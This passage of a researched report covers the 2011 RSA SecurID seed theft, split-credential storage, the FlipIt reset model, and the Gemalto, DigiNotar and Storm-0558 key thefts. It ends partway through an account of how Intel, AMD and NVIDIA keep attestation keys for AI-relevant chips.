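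Avivah Litan of Gartner estimated that replacing each token would cost $1.30, including overhead, support and shipping, which comes to $52 million for 40 million tokens. At that price, EMC's second-quarter charge would have paid for 51 million tokens, more than anyone believed to be in use. Either the tokens cost more than Litan thought, or a good part of the money paid for other help for customers, such as risk-based authentication.

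The charge was about a third of one per cent of EMC's total revenue of $20 billion, so the company's prediction in March of no material effect on its results held up reasonably well. RSA still grew in 2011, but that is weak evidence that customers still trusted SecurID, because EMC credited the rise in RSA's product sales mainly to its security management and compliance products, a different line of business.

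EMC's accounts also leave out what customers spent. The SecurityWeek writer's company assembled a team from operations, customer support and finance, reviewed its logs and server protections, called other suppliers to ask what switching would involve, and answered two waves of questions from its own clients. By the time RSA offered new tokens, the company had already decided to replace all of its old ones. Every customer that replaced its tokens had to pay its own staff to distribute the new ones and help people who could not log in.

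There is no published total for the cost of this work, but the cost of a password reset gives a rough idea. Gartner found in 2004 that a help desk call for a new password cost one large drinks company $17.23. Handing an employee a new fob and registering it probably takes at least as much effort. If it cost about the same, customers would together have spent more than EMC's $66.3 million by the time they had replaced four million tokens.

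Some customers left RSA. Kuzma told eWeek that four, including a firm that worked with the Defense Department, had called him the morning after the letter to ask for alternatives. He planned to move customers to CRYPTOCard, which gave them more control over how their codes were generated. SafeNet, another rival, offered RSA's customers programmable tokens, according to eWeek. It promised that the enterprise would have "ultimate control", according to Channel Insider's *SafeNet Tries to Lure Away RSA SecureID Customers*.

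### Where makers kept the seeds afterwards

Kenneth Weiss, who had developed the technology that became SecurID and had once run the company, made the harshest criticism. He told SecureIDNews (*RSA breach threatens trust in one-time passcodes*, 2011) that every few years a well-meaning executive had suggested storing the seeds on a corporate computer, and that he had always explained why this was unnecessary and dangerous. He believed RSA later did it "for internal convenience", and compared the company to a maker of bank vaults that keeps the combinations online.

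Weiss was by then developing a competing product, and he did not explain how he knew where RSA had kept the seeds in 2011. But his point about design does not depend on that. A token maker takes no part in its customers' logins. It needs the seeds only when it programs the tokens and when it delivers or resends the records, and it can do all of this on computers with no outside connection. *The RSA SecurID Problem* had recommended the same for backup copies. Customers who lost their records would get slower service.

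RSA has since published more about how it delivers seeds than about how it stores them. RSA's *New Delivery Method for Token Seed Records* describes a procedure in which a customer downloads an encrypted file of seeds and then obtains the decryption code separately, using the details of that batch of tokens. Customers can still ask for a CD instead. RSA says a special programme for government customers includes two hardware keys in the package. These measures protect the records on their way to the customer, but they would hinder a thief inside RSA only if RSA kept the files and the codes in separate places. The 150-day limit on requests for replacement records, which RSA announced after the theft, may have done more to hinder such a thief, if RSA deletes the records when the period ends.

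Other suppliers have chosen different policies. According to SurePassID's *Can I access previously sent seed files for my tokens?*, the company deletes every copy of the seeds once the customer has received them and tested a token, so a customer that loses its file can't get another. Symantec's VIP service keeps the seeds, which the token manufacturers upload to it. Broadcom's *Symantec VIP requests for token "seed file" information* tells customers that they can't have them, because leaked copies could expose the system to fraud. VIP checks the logins itself, which gives it a reason to keep the seeds that RSA didn't have. This policy protects customers from one another's carelessness but makes the service a central store of secrets for all of them.

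### Splitting a credential between two servers

In October 2012, at its conference in London, RSA introduced a product called Distributed Credential Protection. It divides stored passwords and other credentials between two servers so that the contents of either one are useless to a thief, according to Help Net Security's *RSA helps thwart smash-and-grab credential theft*. RSA said that academics had discussed the idea for some time, according to Packet Storm's *RSA splits passwords in two to foil hackers' attacks*, although GCN (2012) called the scheme new. *A New Two-Server Approach for Authentication with Short Secrets* (Brainard, Juels and colleagues, 2003) had described an earlier system from RSA's own laboratories. The paper's first author, John Brainard, also designed SecurID's original function.

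Eric Baize, who led product security at EMC, explained the method in Dell's *Split-value Cryptographic Authentication*. The method uses exclusive or (XOR), which compares two bits and gives 0 if they are the same and 1 if they differ. Suppose the secret is 1011. The system draws a random number, 0110, and stores it on the "red" server. It then applies XOR to each bit of the secret and the random number to get 1101, which it stores on the "blue" server. Applying XOR to the two stored numbers recovers the secret.

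A thief with only the blue share, 1101, learns nothing about the secret. Each of the sixteen possible four-bit secrets would pair this blue share with a different red share, and the system was equally likely to have drawn any of those red shares. A thief with only the red share also learns nothing, because it is a random number.

At regular intervals the system refreshes the shares by drawing another random number, here 0011, and applying it to both. The secret stays the same, but an old share can no longer be combined with a new one to recover it.

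| Shares | Red server | Blue server | Result of combining them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the refresh | 0110 | 1101 | 1011, the secret |
| After the refresh | 0101 | 1110 | 1011, the secret |
| Old red share with new blue share | 0110 | 1110 | 1000, wrong |

A thief who copies the red server in January and the blue server in June cannot recover the secret if the system has refreshed the shares in between. He needs the contents of both servers from the same period between refreshes.

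The servers can also check a password without putting the shares together. Suppose the user types 1011. The login page draws a fresh random number, say 1000, and sends it to the red server. It sends the blue server the typed password combined with that number, 0011. Each server then combines what it receives with its stored share. Red gets 1110 from 0110 and 1000, and blue gets 1110 from 1101 and 0011. The results match only if the typed password is correct. In this simplified version, somebody still has to compare the two results. The real product does the comparison cryptographically.

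Baize saw the product as an answer to a general problem. For almost 40 years, he wrote, designers had built security around a server that everyone trusts, such as a key server or a certificate authority, and skilled intruders had turned it into a "single point of security failure". *RSA Distributed Credential Protection* (2012) praised the cryptography but concluded that RSA was solving the wrong problem. An expert quoted by Packet Storm thought the product would prevent only a minority of attacks. That is plausible, because splitting protects passwords in storage, but thieves can also collect them one at a time from the people who type them. Bulk theft was still a serious problem, and RSA's marketing manager counted more than 50 million stolen passwords in 2012 alone.

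RSA sold the product for passwords, PINs and answers to security questions. A customer's SecurID server could not use the simple method above for its seeds, because it has to compute H(K, T) as well as compare two values. The hashes of two shares cannot be combined to give the hash of the seed, so two servers can do the calculation jointly only with much heavier cryptography. The maker's store is easier to split. The maker never checks a login, so it could keep each seed in two shares and send them to the customer separately.

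### FlipIt and the case for frequent resetting

RSA's researchers also asked how often a defender should change secrets that a thief may already have. *FlipIt* (van Dijk, Juels and colleagues, 2012) models this problem as a game and names the theft from RSA as one of the attacks that prompted the work. Three of its four authors worked at RSA Laboratories, and the fourth was Ronald Rivest, a co-inventor of the RSA algorithm.

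The game has two players, a defender and an attacker, who compete for a resource such as a key, a password or a whole network. Each has a button. Pushing it gives the player control, or keeps it if he already has it, and costs a fixed amount. For the attacker a push stands for a break-in, and for the defender it stands for a reset, such as issuing a new key. Neither can see the other's pushes, so a player learns who was in control only by pushing his own button. A player's benefit is

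fraction of time in control − (cost of a move × moves per unit of time).

Suppose a reset costs the defender as much as one day of control is worth, and a break-in costs the attacker as much as two days. The defender resets every 10 days and the attacker breaks in every 20, and neither knows the other's timetable. On average, a break-in comes halfway between two resets, so the attacker has control for 5 days out of every 20. The attacker's net benefit per day is 0.25 − 2/20 = 0.15, and the defender's is 0.75 − 1/10 = 0.65.

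If the defender resets every three days instead, a break-in still costs the attacker two but brings him only a day and a half of control on average, so he does better by giving up. The defender then has control all the time and a benefit of 1 − 1/3, or about 0.67, which is slightly more than before even though she resets over three times as often.

An attacker who can tell when the last reset happened is harder to drive out, because he can strike right after it and keep control for the full three days. To make this unprofitable, the defender would have to reset more often than every two days or at unpredictable intervals. Van Dijk and colleagues concluded that defenders should expect thieves to steal even their cryptographic keys, make resets as easy as possible, and monitor their systems closely.

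In *Defending Against the Unknown Enemy*, Bowers, van Dijk and colleagues applied the model to a company with 10,000 keys that protect employees' documents. They assumed that an attack costs $10,000 and steals every key, and that each stolen key earns the thief $4 a year. The thief therefore earns $40,000 a year and recovers the cost of the attack in three months. If the company resets its keys slightly more often than that, at $1 a key, a profit-seeking thief has no reason to attack. This protection costs the company about $4 per key per year, compared with an assumed loss of $200 a year for each key a thief holds. These amounts are illustrative, and the result depends heavily on a reset costing $1.

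Resetting a fob with a fixed seed is expensive because the fob has to be replaced. Replacing it every three months would cost about $74 per user per year, at Litan's price for the token and the drinks company's price for a help-desk call, and each replacement would interrupt people's work. A programmable token or a phone app can receive a new seed without a delivery. In 2011, Mark Diodati of Gartner told SecureIDNews that he expected customers to move to phone apps, though he gave other reasons for thinking that tokens remained secure.

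FlipIt fits the theft from RSA less well than its origin suggests. In the game, the attacker's reward grows with the time he has control. Van Dijk and colleagues distinguished this from a "one-time mission", and a spy who wants one set of designs may need control for only a few hours. Resetting the secret stops him only if it happens after he steals the secret and before he uses it. The attack on Lockheed came 65 days after RSA's announcement, so monthly replacement would have made the stolen seeds useless by then, but replacement every three months might not have.

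### What division would have changed in 2011

The basic game also treats the resource as indivisible, as does *BG-FlipIn* (2025), which extends the game to insiders. *FlipThem* extended the game to several resources. According to *FlipDyn in Graphs* (2024), the attacker must take all the resources in one version and needs only one in the other. Which version applies to a divided store of seeds depends on how the maker divides it and what the thief wants.

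If the thieves copied seeds from a store at RSA, as the evidence suggests, then keeping a separate store for each customer, with separate keys and separate staff accounts, would have limited one break-in to one customer. RSA could have warned that customer by name and replaced only its tokens, avoiding almost all of the $66.3 million charge. The thieves would have had to repeat their work for each company whose seeds they wanted. But separate stores would have done very little to protect Lockheed from thieves who wanted only its seeds. They would have needed to break into only one store, and a label with the customer's name would have helped them find it.

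If the secrets are divided by production batch, the theft of one batch exposes some users at every company that bought from it. Bellovin's suggestion of a new master secret every day would have had this effect, as would a separate store for each batch of random seeds. If a contractor had 10,000 tokens, drawn equally from 20 batches, the theft of one batch would expose 500 of its users. That is a great improvement if the thief needs to impersonate one particular person, because the chance that he has the right seed is only 1 in 20. It helps less if any user's login will do, as at Lockheed, where one partner's login was enough to get into the network. A thief who had stolen the PINs of ten employees at random would have about a 40% chance that at least one of them carried a token from the exposed batch.

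Splitting every seed between two servers would have protected Lockheed and every other customer, because an intruder who copied only one server would have had random numbers that couldn't produce a tokencode. Bowers and colleagues reasoned that dividing a key among several servers multiplies the attacker's work by the number of servers, since he has to take them all. This is true only if each server requires a new break-in. RSA's intruders had worked their way up to privileged accounts, and one account with access to both servers would have given them both shares. They may also have been inside for months, so refreshing the shares would have helped only if they never held both servers between one refresh and the next. Even if they could have taken both servers, a second break-in would have given RSA's monitoring, which did detect the theft, another chance to detect it in time.

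Splitting also would not have protected the seeds at every stage. Each seed has to be whole when the factory programs the token and again when the customer's server checks a login. An intruder at the factory could have copied the seeds of tokens made while he was there, and an intruder at Lockheed could have attacked Lockheed's own server. Splitting protects the maker's stock of seeds from earlier years, which was probably the most valuable target at RSA.

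RSA could also have deleted its copy of each seed once the customer had received and tested the token, under a policy like SurePassID's. A thief would then have found only the seeds of tokens still awaiting delivery or testing, and could have used them against Lockheed only if it had an order on the way. Deletion needs no new cryptography and no second server, but a customer that loses its own records then has to replace every token.

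## Later thefts of central keys and the limits of public-key systems, 2011 to 2024

Deleting seeds after delivery does not protect them on their way to the customer. SIM cards, the chips that identify mobile phones to their networks, hold similar secret keys. According to documents that The Intercept (2015) published, British and American intelligence agencies were collecting these keys in transit a year before the theft from RSA.

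### Gemalto and the keys in SIM cards

Each SIM card holds a secret key called Ki. The company that prepares the card writes Ki onto the chip and sends the phone operator a file of the keys for the whole batch. When a phone connects, the network checks that the card's Ki matches the one in its records, and the phone and the network then encrypt their traffic. Ki is therefore a shared secret, like a SecurID seed. Gemalto, the largest manufacturer, made about 2 billion cards a year for some 450 operators.

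A stolen Ki is worse than a stolen seed in one respect, because replacing the SIM card protects only later calls. The card uses the same Ki throughout its life, so a listener who has recorded a phone's encrypted calls for a year and then obtains its Ki can decrypt all of them. A stolen seed becomes useless once the customer disables the token.

The documents came from the whistleblower Edward Snowden and mostly describe the work of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. Its staff searched the e-mail of people at phone operators and card makers for files of keys. In trials between December 2009 and March 2010, they read the mail of 130 people for two weeks and obtained nearly 8,000 keys, each matched to a particular phone. In another two weeks, they obtained 85,000 keys from six e-mail addresses. GCHQ noted that many card makers sent keys with encryption it could break, and occasionally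 sent them unencrypted.

GCHQ also targeted Gemalto's own network. One slide reports malware on several of the company's computers and includes the line "we believe we have their entire network". The Intercept concluded that the agencies had stolen Gemalto's keys in bulk.

Gemalto (2015) replied six days later. It accepted that an operation by the two agencies had "probably happened", but denied that the attacks on its network could have led to a massive theft of keys. It had detected two sophisticated attacks in 2010. In June somebody had tried to spy on the office network of a French site, and in July somebody had sent an operator malicious e-mails that appeared to come from Gemalto. The company said that the intruders had reached only its office networks, that it kept SIM keys on separate networks with no outside connection, and that by 2010 it normally sent keys to operators through a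 secure system. It also said it had never sold cards to four of the twelve operators named in the documents, including the Somali one that had reportedly lost 300,000 keys.

Both accounts are compatible with a large theft of keys in transit, much of it from companies other than Gemalto. They differ on whether the agencies also got into Gemalto's own store, and the evidence is poor. The slide is a boast, and no published list of keys supports it. Gemalto spent less than a week checking four or five years of activity for intruders who were very good at hiding.

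Gemalto also pointed out that GCHQ's trial had failed against Pakistani operators, who used Gemalto's secure transfer system. This suggests that the system worked, but the trial ended before the two attacks that Gemalto detected, so its results are not evidence of what those attacks achieved. GCHQ already held keys from two Pakistani operators, and The Intercept does not report where GCHQ got them.

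The company was less convincing when it argued that a thief could use the keys only against old second-generation (2G) networks, because a thief with keys for newer cards could not connect to the network and so could not spy. The eavesdropping that The Intercept described does not require a connection, since the spy records radio traffic and decrypts it later. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, told the site that the keys mattered most for the newer networks, because a spy could break 2G encryption without them.

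RSA was therefore not an exceptional target. Makers of shared secrets attract spies because one maker serves many customers, although customers also hold large numbers of secrets. According to The Intercept, the journalist Laura Poitras had earlier reported that Australia's signals intelligence agency stole about 1.8 million keys from one Indonesian operator in 2013.

### What a thief can do with a signing key

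With public-key cryptography, the operator's file would contain only public keys, and nobody could use a stolen copy to impersonate a phone. But a verifier that accepts certificates depends on the key that signed them, and the damage from stealing that key differs in scope from the damage from stealing a store of shared secrets.

A thief who copies a store of shared secrets can impersonate the tokens or other devices listed in it. He cannot invent a new token, because the server would look up its serial number and find no seed. Tokens that the factory makes later are also safe, unless it derives their seeds from a master secret that the thief has stolen too.

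There is no such list for a signing key. Suppose the toy key pair from the earlier example, with the private number 7 and the public numbers 33 and 3, belongs to a certificate authority. Let the number 2 stand for the statement "this public key belongs to the finance ministry". A thief who has the 7 raises 2 to the power 7, which gives 128, divides by 33 and gets the remainder 29. He attaches 29 to the statement as its signature. A verifier raises 29 to the power 3, which gives 24,389, divides by 33 and gets the remainder 2. This matches the statement, so the verifier accepts the certificate, although the ministry never asked for it and the authority has no record of it.

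The thief can do the same for any other statement. To a verifier, an unfamiliar device is not a sign of fraud, because certificates exist to let verifiers accept devices they have not encountered before. The thief can keep creating identities until verifiers stop trusting the key.

Revoking the key can stop the thief much sooner than replacing tokens would, because nobody has to wait for a new token, but it also invalidates honest holders' certificates.

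### DigiNotar, 2011

DigiNotar was a Dutch certificate authority that issued certificates for websites, electronic signatures and government services. Browsers accepted its website certificates as proof that a site belonged to its stated owner. An intruder entered DigiNotar's outer network on 17 June 2011, eleven days after RSA offered to replace its customers' tokens. On 1 July the intruder reached the servers that issued certificates, and on 10 July issued the first false one.

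*Black Tulip*, Fox-IT's final report on the DigiNotar breach (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), identified 531 false certificates in names such as Google, Facebook, Skype and the CIA. The investigators recovered only 333 of them. They could not establish the true total because the intruder had controlled all eight certificate servers and deleted records, and DigiNotar had kept its logs on the same servers.

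DigiNotar stored its signing keys in hardware security modules, and the investigators reported no evidence that the intruder had copied one. Even without a copy, he could use a server he controlled to get signatures from the module whenever a key was active. Activating a key required a smartcard, but some keys were always active because the software automatically signed regular lists of revoked certificates. Hoogstraaten and colleagues could rule out misuse only for the authority that served retail card payments, whose smartcard had reportedly been in a vault throughout.

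The module probably limited how long the intruder could sign. The last known false certificates date from 20 July, and the last traces of him in the network from 24 July. But the certificates he signed did not expire when his access ended. He was in the network for a few weeks, and his certificate for Google's sites was valid for two years, until July 2013.

DigiNotar discovered the false certificates on 19 July, when it restored an automatic test that had stopped working. The test checked issued certificates against the company's office records and found a mismatch. Staff revoked the false certificates they knew of and believed by the end of the month that they had contained the incident. But the intruder had issued another 124 on 20 July, and staff had missed the Google certificate, whose serial number survived only in a deleted file.

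A Gmail user in Iran found the fraudulent Google certificate and, on 28 August, posted the warning that Chrome had displayed. Chrome runs an extra check on certificates for Google's own sites, and this one had failed. By then somebody had been using it for weeks to intercept the traffic of people trying to reach Google. Browsers at 298,140 IP addresses had sent DigiNotar requests to check whether the certificate was still valid, and about 95% of those addresses were in Iran. Hoogstraaten and colleagues call this a very rough guide to the number of victims, since several people can share an address and some older browsers never sent such requests. *Analysis of ‘Operation Black Tulip’*, by the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, mentions reports of two months of eavesdropping, but the requests show large-scale use only from 4 to 29 August.

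DigiNotar's server had returned a "good" status for the certificate to all those browsers. Following standard practice, it rejected only revoked certificates, and nobody could revoke a certificate that DigiNotar did not know about. On 1 September, on Fox-IT's advice, the company changed the server to approve only certificates in its own records. The change blocked the unknown certificates at once and gave verifiers something like the token server's list of known devices.

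Even that could not restore trust in DigiNotar. The intruder might have made false certificates that differed from genuine ones only in the public key, and a check of serial numbers would have approved them. Hoogstraaten and colleagues therefore concluded that nobody could rely on any certificate from the affected authorities, including those issued before the break-in.

The Dutch government publicly withdrew its trust in DigiNotar on 3 September, and most browser makers that had not already done so followed. According to Bits of Freedom's *DigiNotar breach leads to grave security concerns* (2011), the government moved to other authorities because it could not rule out false government certificates. The databases on the eight servers listed about 124,000 certificates, including expired and test ones. There was fewer than one known false certificate for every 200 listed, so almost everyone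 who had to find a replacement was an honest customer.

DigiNotar's government certificates were not revoked until 28 September, and most of its other public certificates not until 1 November. Even then, the Dutch tax administration kept some of its certificates, with additional safeguards, and accepted the remaining risk. The Dutch Safety Board's *Investigation Diginotar* called for a strong improvement in the government's digital safety.

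DigiNotar filed for bankruptcy on 19 September, 22 days after the Gmail user's post. RSA had survived its own breach and increased its sales, perhaps partly because its customers could keep using their old tokens, at some risk, until replacements arrived. DigiNotar's certificates, by contrast, were of very little use once browsers rejected them.

### Storm-0558, 2023

In May and June 2023 a group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 used a stolen Microsoft signing key to read e-mail in Exchange Online, the company's mail service. This time the thieves had a copy of the key itself. The main public account is the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The board, made up of US officials and private experts, described the group as affiliated with China.

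The key signed login tokens, which here are pieces of data, not devices. When a user logs in, Microsoft's identity system issues a token, a signed statement of who the user is, and the mail service opens the mailbox if the signature is valid. Storm-0558 wrote its own tokens and signed them with Microsoft's key, so it needed no passwords and did not have to break into any victim's network.

The group entered mailboxes at 22 organisations and 503 related personal accounts. Its victims included Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, the US ambassador to China, Nicholas Burns, and Congressman Don Bacon. It downloaded about 60,000 e-mails from the State Department alone. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board, it could have opened essentially any Exchange Online account. Microsoft believes the group chose few targets partly to avoid detection, so the number of victims understates the access the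 key gave.

#### An old key with too wide a reach

Microsoft had created the key in 2016 and intended to retire it in March 2021. It replaced the keys for consumer accounts infrequently and by hand, and in 2021 it stopped replacing them after a major cloud outage linked to the manual process. It had automated key replacement only for business accounts, and it had no alarm to warn staff that a key was getting old. The key therefore still worked 26 months after its planned retirement.

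The outage helps explain why Microsoft stopped replacing keys manually. Replacing a signing key costs far less than replacing millions of fobs, but a mistake can lock out many users at once. The outage does not explain why Microsoft left the old key in use for two more years. The Cyber Safety Review Board found that the key would not have been valid in 2023 if Microsoft had continued the manual replacements, finished automating them or set up an alarm for old keys.

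Microsoft intended the key to work only for consumer accounts, but a signing key works wherever the software checking its signatures accepts it. Customers had asked for a single place to look up Microsoft's public keys, so Microsoft provided a common list for consumer and business accounts. It did not adequately update the software that its own developers and partners used to check login tokens, and some services, including mail, therefore accepted either kind of key for either kind of account. These services verified that a Microsoft key had signed the token but did not check whether that key was valid for a State Department mailbox.

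#### Detection and what remained unknown

The State Department noticed the intrusion on 15 June, and the next day a rule its security staff had written, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", raised several alerts. The rule flagged unusual access to mailboxes, using a log that Microsoft supplied only to customers with a premium licence. Microsoft at first suspected stolen passwords or infected devices, and did not establish until 26 June that the intruders were using its own key.

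After Microsoft invalidated the key, the group almost immediately turned to phishing, which suggests that it had lost its access. Invalidating the key also helped the investigation, because no legitimate system was still using it and any further attempt to sign with it had to come from the thieves.

Microsoft could not determine how or when the group had obtained the key. It considered 46 hypotheses, including an insider and a quantum computer able to break public-key cryptography. In September 2023 it announced that the most probable source was a crash dump, a snapshot of a program's memory saved when the program fails. By November it had told the Cyber Safety Review Board that it had found no crash dump containing the key, but it did not correct the public statement until March 2024. The same group had broken into Microsoft's corporate network in 2021 through an engineer's account. Microsoft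 thought the two intrusions were probably connected but had no direct evidence. It also could not determine whether the group had taken other keys.

The board was right to treat this as more serious than the loss of the key itself. Microsoft could replace the key, but it could not be sure it had closed the route the thieves had used to get it. RSA, by contrast, knew in March 2011 what information the attackers had taken, though it would not tell its customers.

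Google told the board that it had linked at least one entity tied to Storm-0558 to the group responsible for the 2011 SecurID theft. In its summary, the board also states that the thieves took the secret keys that generate SecurID codes, which RSA had not confirmed at the time. This is a clearer official statement than General Alexander's, but the board did not investigate the 2011 theft, and it cited a news article and an unnamed source for its account.

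### Limiting what one signing key can do

The Cyber Safety Review Board interviewed all the major US cloud companies and recommended several ways to limit the damage from a stolen signing key. Each was already in use at one or more large companies.

One safeguard is to give each customer a separate key. Microsoft had used a single key for all its consumer accounts, and a flaw made that key work for business accounts too. If Microsoft had used separate keys, and verifiers had enforced the separation, a thief with one customer's key could still have forged any number of login tokens, but only for that customer. Oracle's cloud service requires each customer to have its own key pair, and Amazon's uses signing keys that authorise only specific actions.

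The board also recommended replacing keys automatically and often, for example every month. Regular replacement would have defeated anyone who stole the 2016 key and waited years to use it. It would do less against a thief who could steal the next key the same way, and Microsoft could not rule that out.

A company can also record every login token it issues and reject any that is missing from the record. A thief with the signing key would still need to get his forged token into the record or copy the details of a genuine entry. Google rebuilt its identity system to work this way as far as possible after intruders broke into its network in 2009. The board noted that this approach does not work for outside services that rely on a cloud company's login system.

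Finally, the board advised companies to keep keys in isolated systems such as hardware security modules, though it acknowledged that conventional modules may not handle the largest volumes. The DigiNotar breach shows that the servers allowed to request signatures also have to be isolated.

Replacing signing keys often works better for login tokens than for hardware certificates, such as those that makers of AI chips issue. Login tokens can be short-lived, so verifiers can soon stop accepting the key that signed them. A chip may stay in use for years, and verifiers must trust the key behind its certificate for as long as they accept the chip. A thief with a copy of that key can keep issuing backdated certificates long after the maker has switched to a new key. The maker can prevent this only by destroying the old private key before anyone steals it, or by giving verifiers a list of the chips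 it really made.

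## Where chip makers keep attestation secrets, 2015 to 2026

Every company whose chips perform attestation has signing keys to protect. Whether it also has something like RSA's store of seeds depends on how each chip gets its secret and whether the company keeps a copy. The company can put a secret into the chip and keep a copy, or it can delete its copy, though outsiders then have to trust that it did. Alternatively, the chip can generate a key pair itself and give the company only the public key to certify.

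The fullest public descriptions are of Intel's and AMD's server processors. These matter for AI because NVIDIA's system for keeping a customer's data secret from the computer's owner works only when the AI chip, or GPU, serves a virtual machine that an Intel or AMD processor is protecting (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, 2026). A customer who rents such a server therefore has to check both chips.

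### Intel's two root keys

In 2015 Intel began selling processors with Software Guard Extensions (SGX), which let a program keep its data in an enclave, an area of memory that even the computer's owner is not supposed to be able to read. A later system, Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), protects a whole virtual machine but relies on the same kind of attestation key as SGX.

Each processor receives two secrets at the factory, stored in fuses that nobody can change afterwards. The provisioning root key gives the processor its identity. The root seal key protects data that enclaves save to disk.

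Intel keeps the provisioning root key, as *Supporting Intel® SGX on Multi-Package Platforms* (Johnson, Makaram and colleagues, 2021) states. All four authors worked at Intel. *SinClave* (2023) adds that Intel generates the key at a special facility and that Intel's provisioning service stores it. The key is the closest documented equivalent of RSA's seeds among these chip makers' secrets.

The processor combines the root key with the version numbers of its security software to compute a signing key, the Provisioning Certification Key. Intel does the same calculation with its copy of the root key and publishes a certificate for the matching public key. During an attestation, the processor uses the certification key to certify another key, which signs the report. The verifier follows the chain of certificates back to Intel. Customers can download these certificates in advance and do the checking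 themselves. Intel discontinued an older attestation service on 2 April 2025.

A security update changes the version numbers and therefore the certification key, so Intel has to issue a new certificate for a processor it may have sold years earlier. Intel's copy of the root key lets it issue the certificate without contacting the processor. RSA needed its customers' seeds only until delivery, or a little longer, but Intel has a use for its copies as long as it supports the processor. With this design, Intel could not follow SurePassID's policy of deleting secrets once the customer has the product.

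Anyone who stole the provisioning keys could compute the certification key of every processor in the store, for any version, and sign false reports that appeared to come from those processors. The thief would have an easier task than RSA's thieves, who needed a particular user's seed and PIN. A verifier often checks only that a report came from some genuine Intel processor, so any key in the store would work. There is no public report of such a theft.

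Intel says it generates the root seal key at random, burns it into the fuses and then "removes all traces of the key". *SinClave* makes a stronger claim, that the processor generates the seal key itself and Intel never knows it, but by Intel's own account its systems briefly hold the key. When a forum user called essencejay asked how anyone could be sure the key was private when Intel also manufactures the processors, Intel's support staff repeated that the company removes every trace. Customers cannot check this. If Intel does remove the key, a thief inside Intel could impersonate processors but could not read the data their enclaves had stored.

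#### Servers with several processors

The processors in a multiprocessor server have to share one identity. When the server first starts, they generate a set of platform keys at random, so Intel has no copy. To get a certificate, the server encrypts the keys Intel needs and sends them to Intel's registration service in a package called a manifest.

Intel's *SGX Multi-Package Attestation Components* describes two ways for a server's owner to register. With direct registration, the service keeps the encrypted keys in its database. With indirect registration, the service uses the keys only long enough to issue the certificate, so the owner has to keep the manifest and send it again whenever the server needs a new certificate. Each certificate records which method the owner chose.

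Under indirect registration, the owner holds the encrypted keys in a manifest, and Intel holds the key that decrypts them. A thief would have to steal from both, as with RSA's two-server product, although Intel combines the two parts every time it issues a certificate. Under direct registration, Intel holds both parts. In either case, the registration service's decryption key is a central secret because it can decrypt the manifest of every owner who uses the service.

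On Intel's forum, a developer called Anandakumar asked why Intel needed the platform keys. Intel's staff replied that only the provisioning keys leave the server and the seal keys stay there, which is reassuring about stored data but doesn't explain why Intel needs the keys it receives. Intel probably wants them for the same reason as with single processors, to compute the certification keys itself. It could instead have had the server send only public keys, signed by the server's processors.

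Random platform keys make recovery easier. A factory reset makes the processors generate new ones, so the owner can replace a stolen platform key without buying new hardware. SecurID customers could not do this with a stolen seed. The reset does not change the secrets in the fuses.

### AMD's certificates on request

AMD calls its protection for virtual machines SEV-SNP. Each processor can sign attestation reports with a Versioned Chip Endorsement Key, which it computes from secrets in its fuses and the version of its firmware. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a technical primer, states that no software can read the fused secrets and that only they can produce the key.

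This is hard to reconcile with how AMD issues certificates. AMD's *Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK) Certificate and KDS Interface Specification* (2025) describes an online Key Distribution System that creates each certificate when a customer requests it and does not store it. The customer supplies the chip's identifier and the firmware versions. To help customers prepare for updates, AMD lets them request certificates for firmware it has not yet released, although the same document lists an error for version numbers above the latest.

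For AMD's Milan generation of processors, a request contains three version numbers from 0 to 127 and one from 0 to 255. That allows 128 × 128 × 128 × 256 combinations, or about 537 million for every chip, and each combination has its own key. AMD has to know a public key before it can certify it. AMD is very unlikely to have computed and stored that many public keys for each chip at the factory, so it almost certainly has the chip's secret, or something else from which it can compute the same keys.

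AMD does not mention retained chip secrets in the specification, but it describes the Key Distribution System as hardware security modules with supporting equipment, so any copies are probably harder to steal than a file on an office network. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, concludes that Intel and AMD almost certainly retain root keys for every processor, though it admits that this is speculative. Intel's own engineers have confirmed it for Intel processors.

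The essay adds that a government could order a maker to hand over the keys, and gives the example of a national security letter, a US demand for records that comes with a gag order. These letters cover only limited kinds of customer records, so they are unlikely to be used to obtain chip keys. But a maker that had deleted its copies would have no keys to hand over under any order.

#### One seed for a cloud company's machines

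AMD also offers cloud companies an alternative key, and its published design includes central seeds. AMD's *Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key (VLEK) Certificate Definition* (2023) provides for one 256-bit seed for each combination of cloud company and processor generation. An AMD service maintains these seeds, according to the security software company enclaive. The cloud company obtains keys derived from its seed and loads them into its processors, as Roth explains in *crypto*, a note on a change to Linux.

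The certificate for such a key names the cloud company but not the chip, so a verifier cannot tell from it which machine signed a report. If a company has 50,000 processors of one generation, the reports from all of them could depend on a single 32-byte seed. AMD does at least use different seeds for different customers, as RSA could have done.

An attacker can do more with a root secret than with a key derived from it. A firmware update normally gives an AMD processor a new key that an attacker cannot compute from the old one. But according to *AMD SEV-SNP*, researchers extracted from Milan processors the secret from which all of a chip's keys are derived. An attacker with that secret can forge attestation reports for any firmware version, so updating the firmware does not stop the forgery.

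Neither AMD document covers its Instinct chips, the ones it sells for AI.

### How a customer checks an NVIDIA GPU

NVIDIA offers attestation on its Hopper and Blackwell GPUs and plans to offer it on the next generation, Rubin, according to Red Hat (2026). Gu and colleagues reconstructed the procedure for the H100, a Hopper chip, partly by intercepting the certificates and reports on a working system. *ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) describes the same main steps.

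Suppose a hospital rents a server with an H100. Before it sends any patient records, it wants to know that the GPU is genuine and running approved firmware. NVIDIA has burned a device identity key into the chip's fuses and certified the matching public key. The hospital's verifier, a program in the protected virtual machine, then checks the GPU as follows.

1. When the GPU starts, permanent code in the chip loads the first piece of changeable firmware and checks its signature. The GPU mixes its fused secret with hashes of the firmware to derive a second key pair, the attestation key. It uses the device identity key to sign a certificate for the new public key.
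2. The verifier collects five certificates. Two come from the GPU, for the attestation key and the device identity key. NVIDIA's driver supplies the other three, which belong to the provisioner authority that certified this GPU, the authority for the GPU model, and the root authority. The verifier replaces the root certificate with its own stored copy, since a tampered driver could supply a false one.
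3. It checks the signatures up to the root and asks NVIDIA's online revocation service about the certificates.
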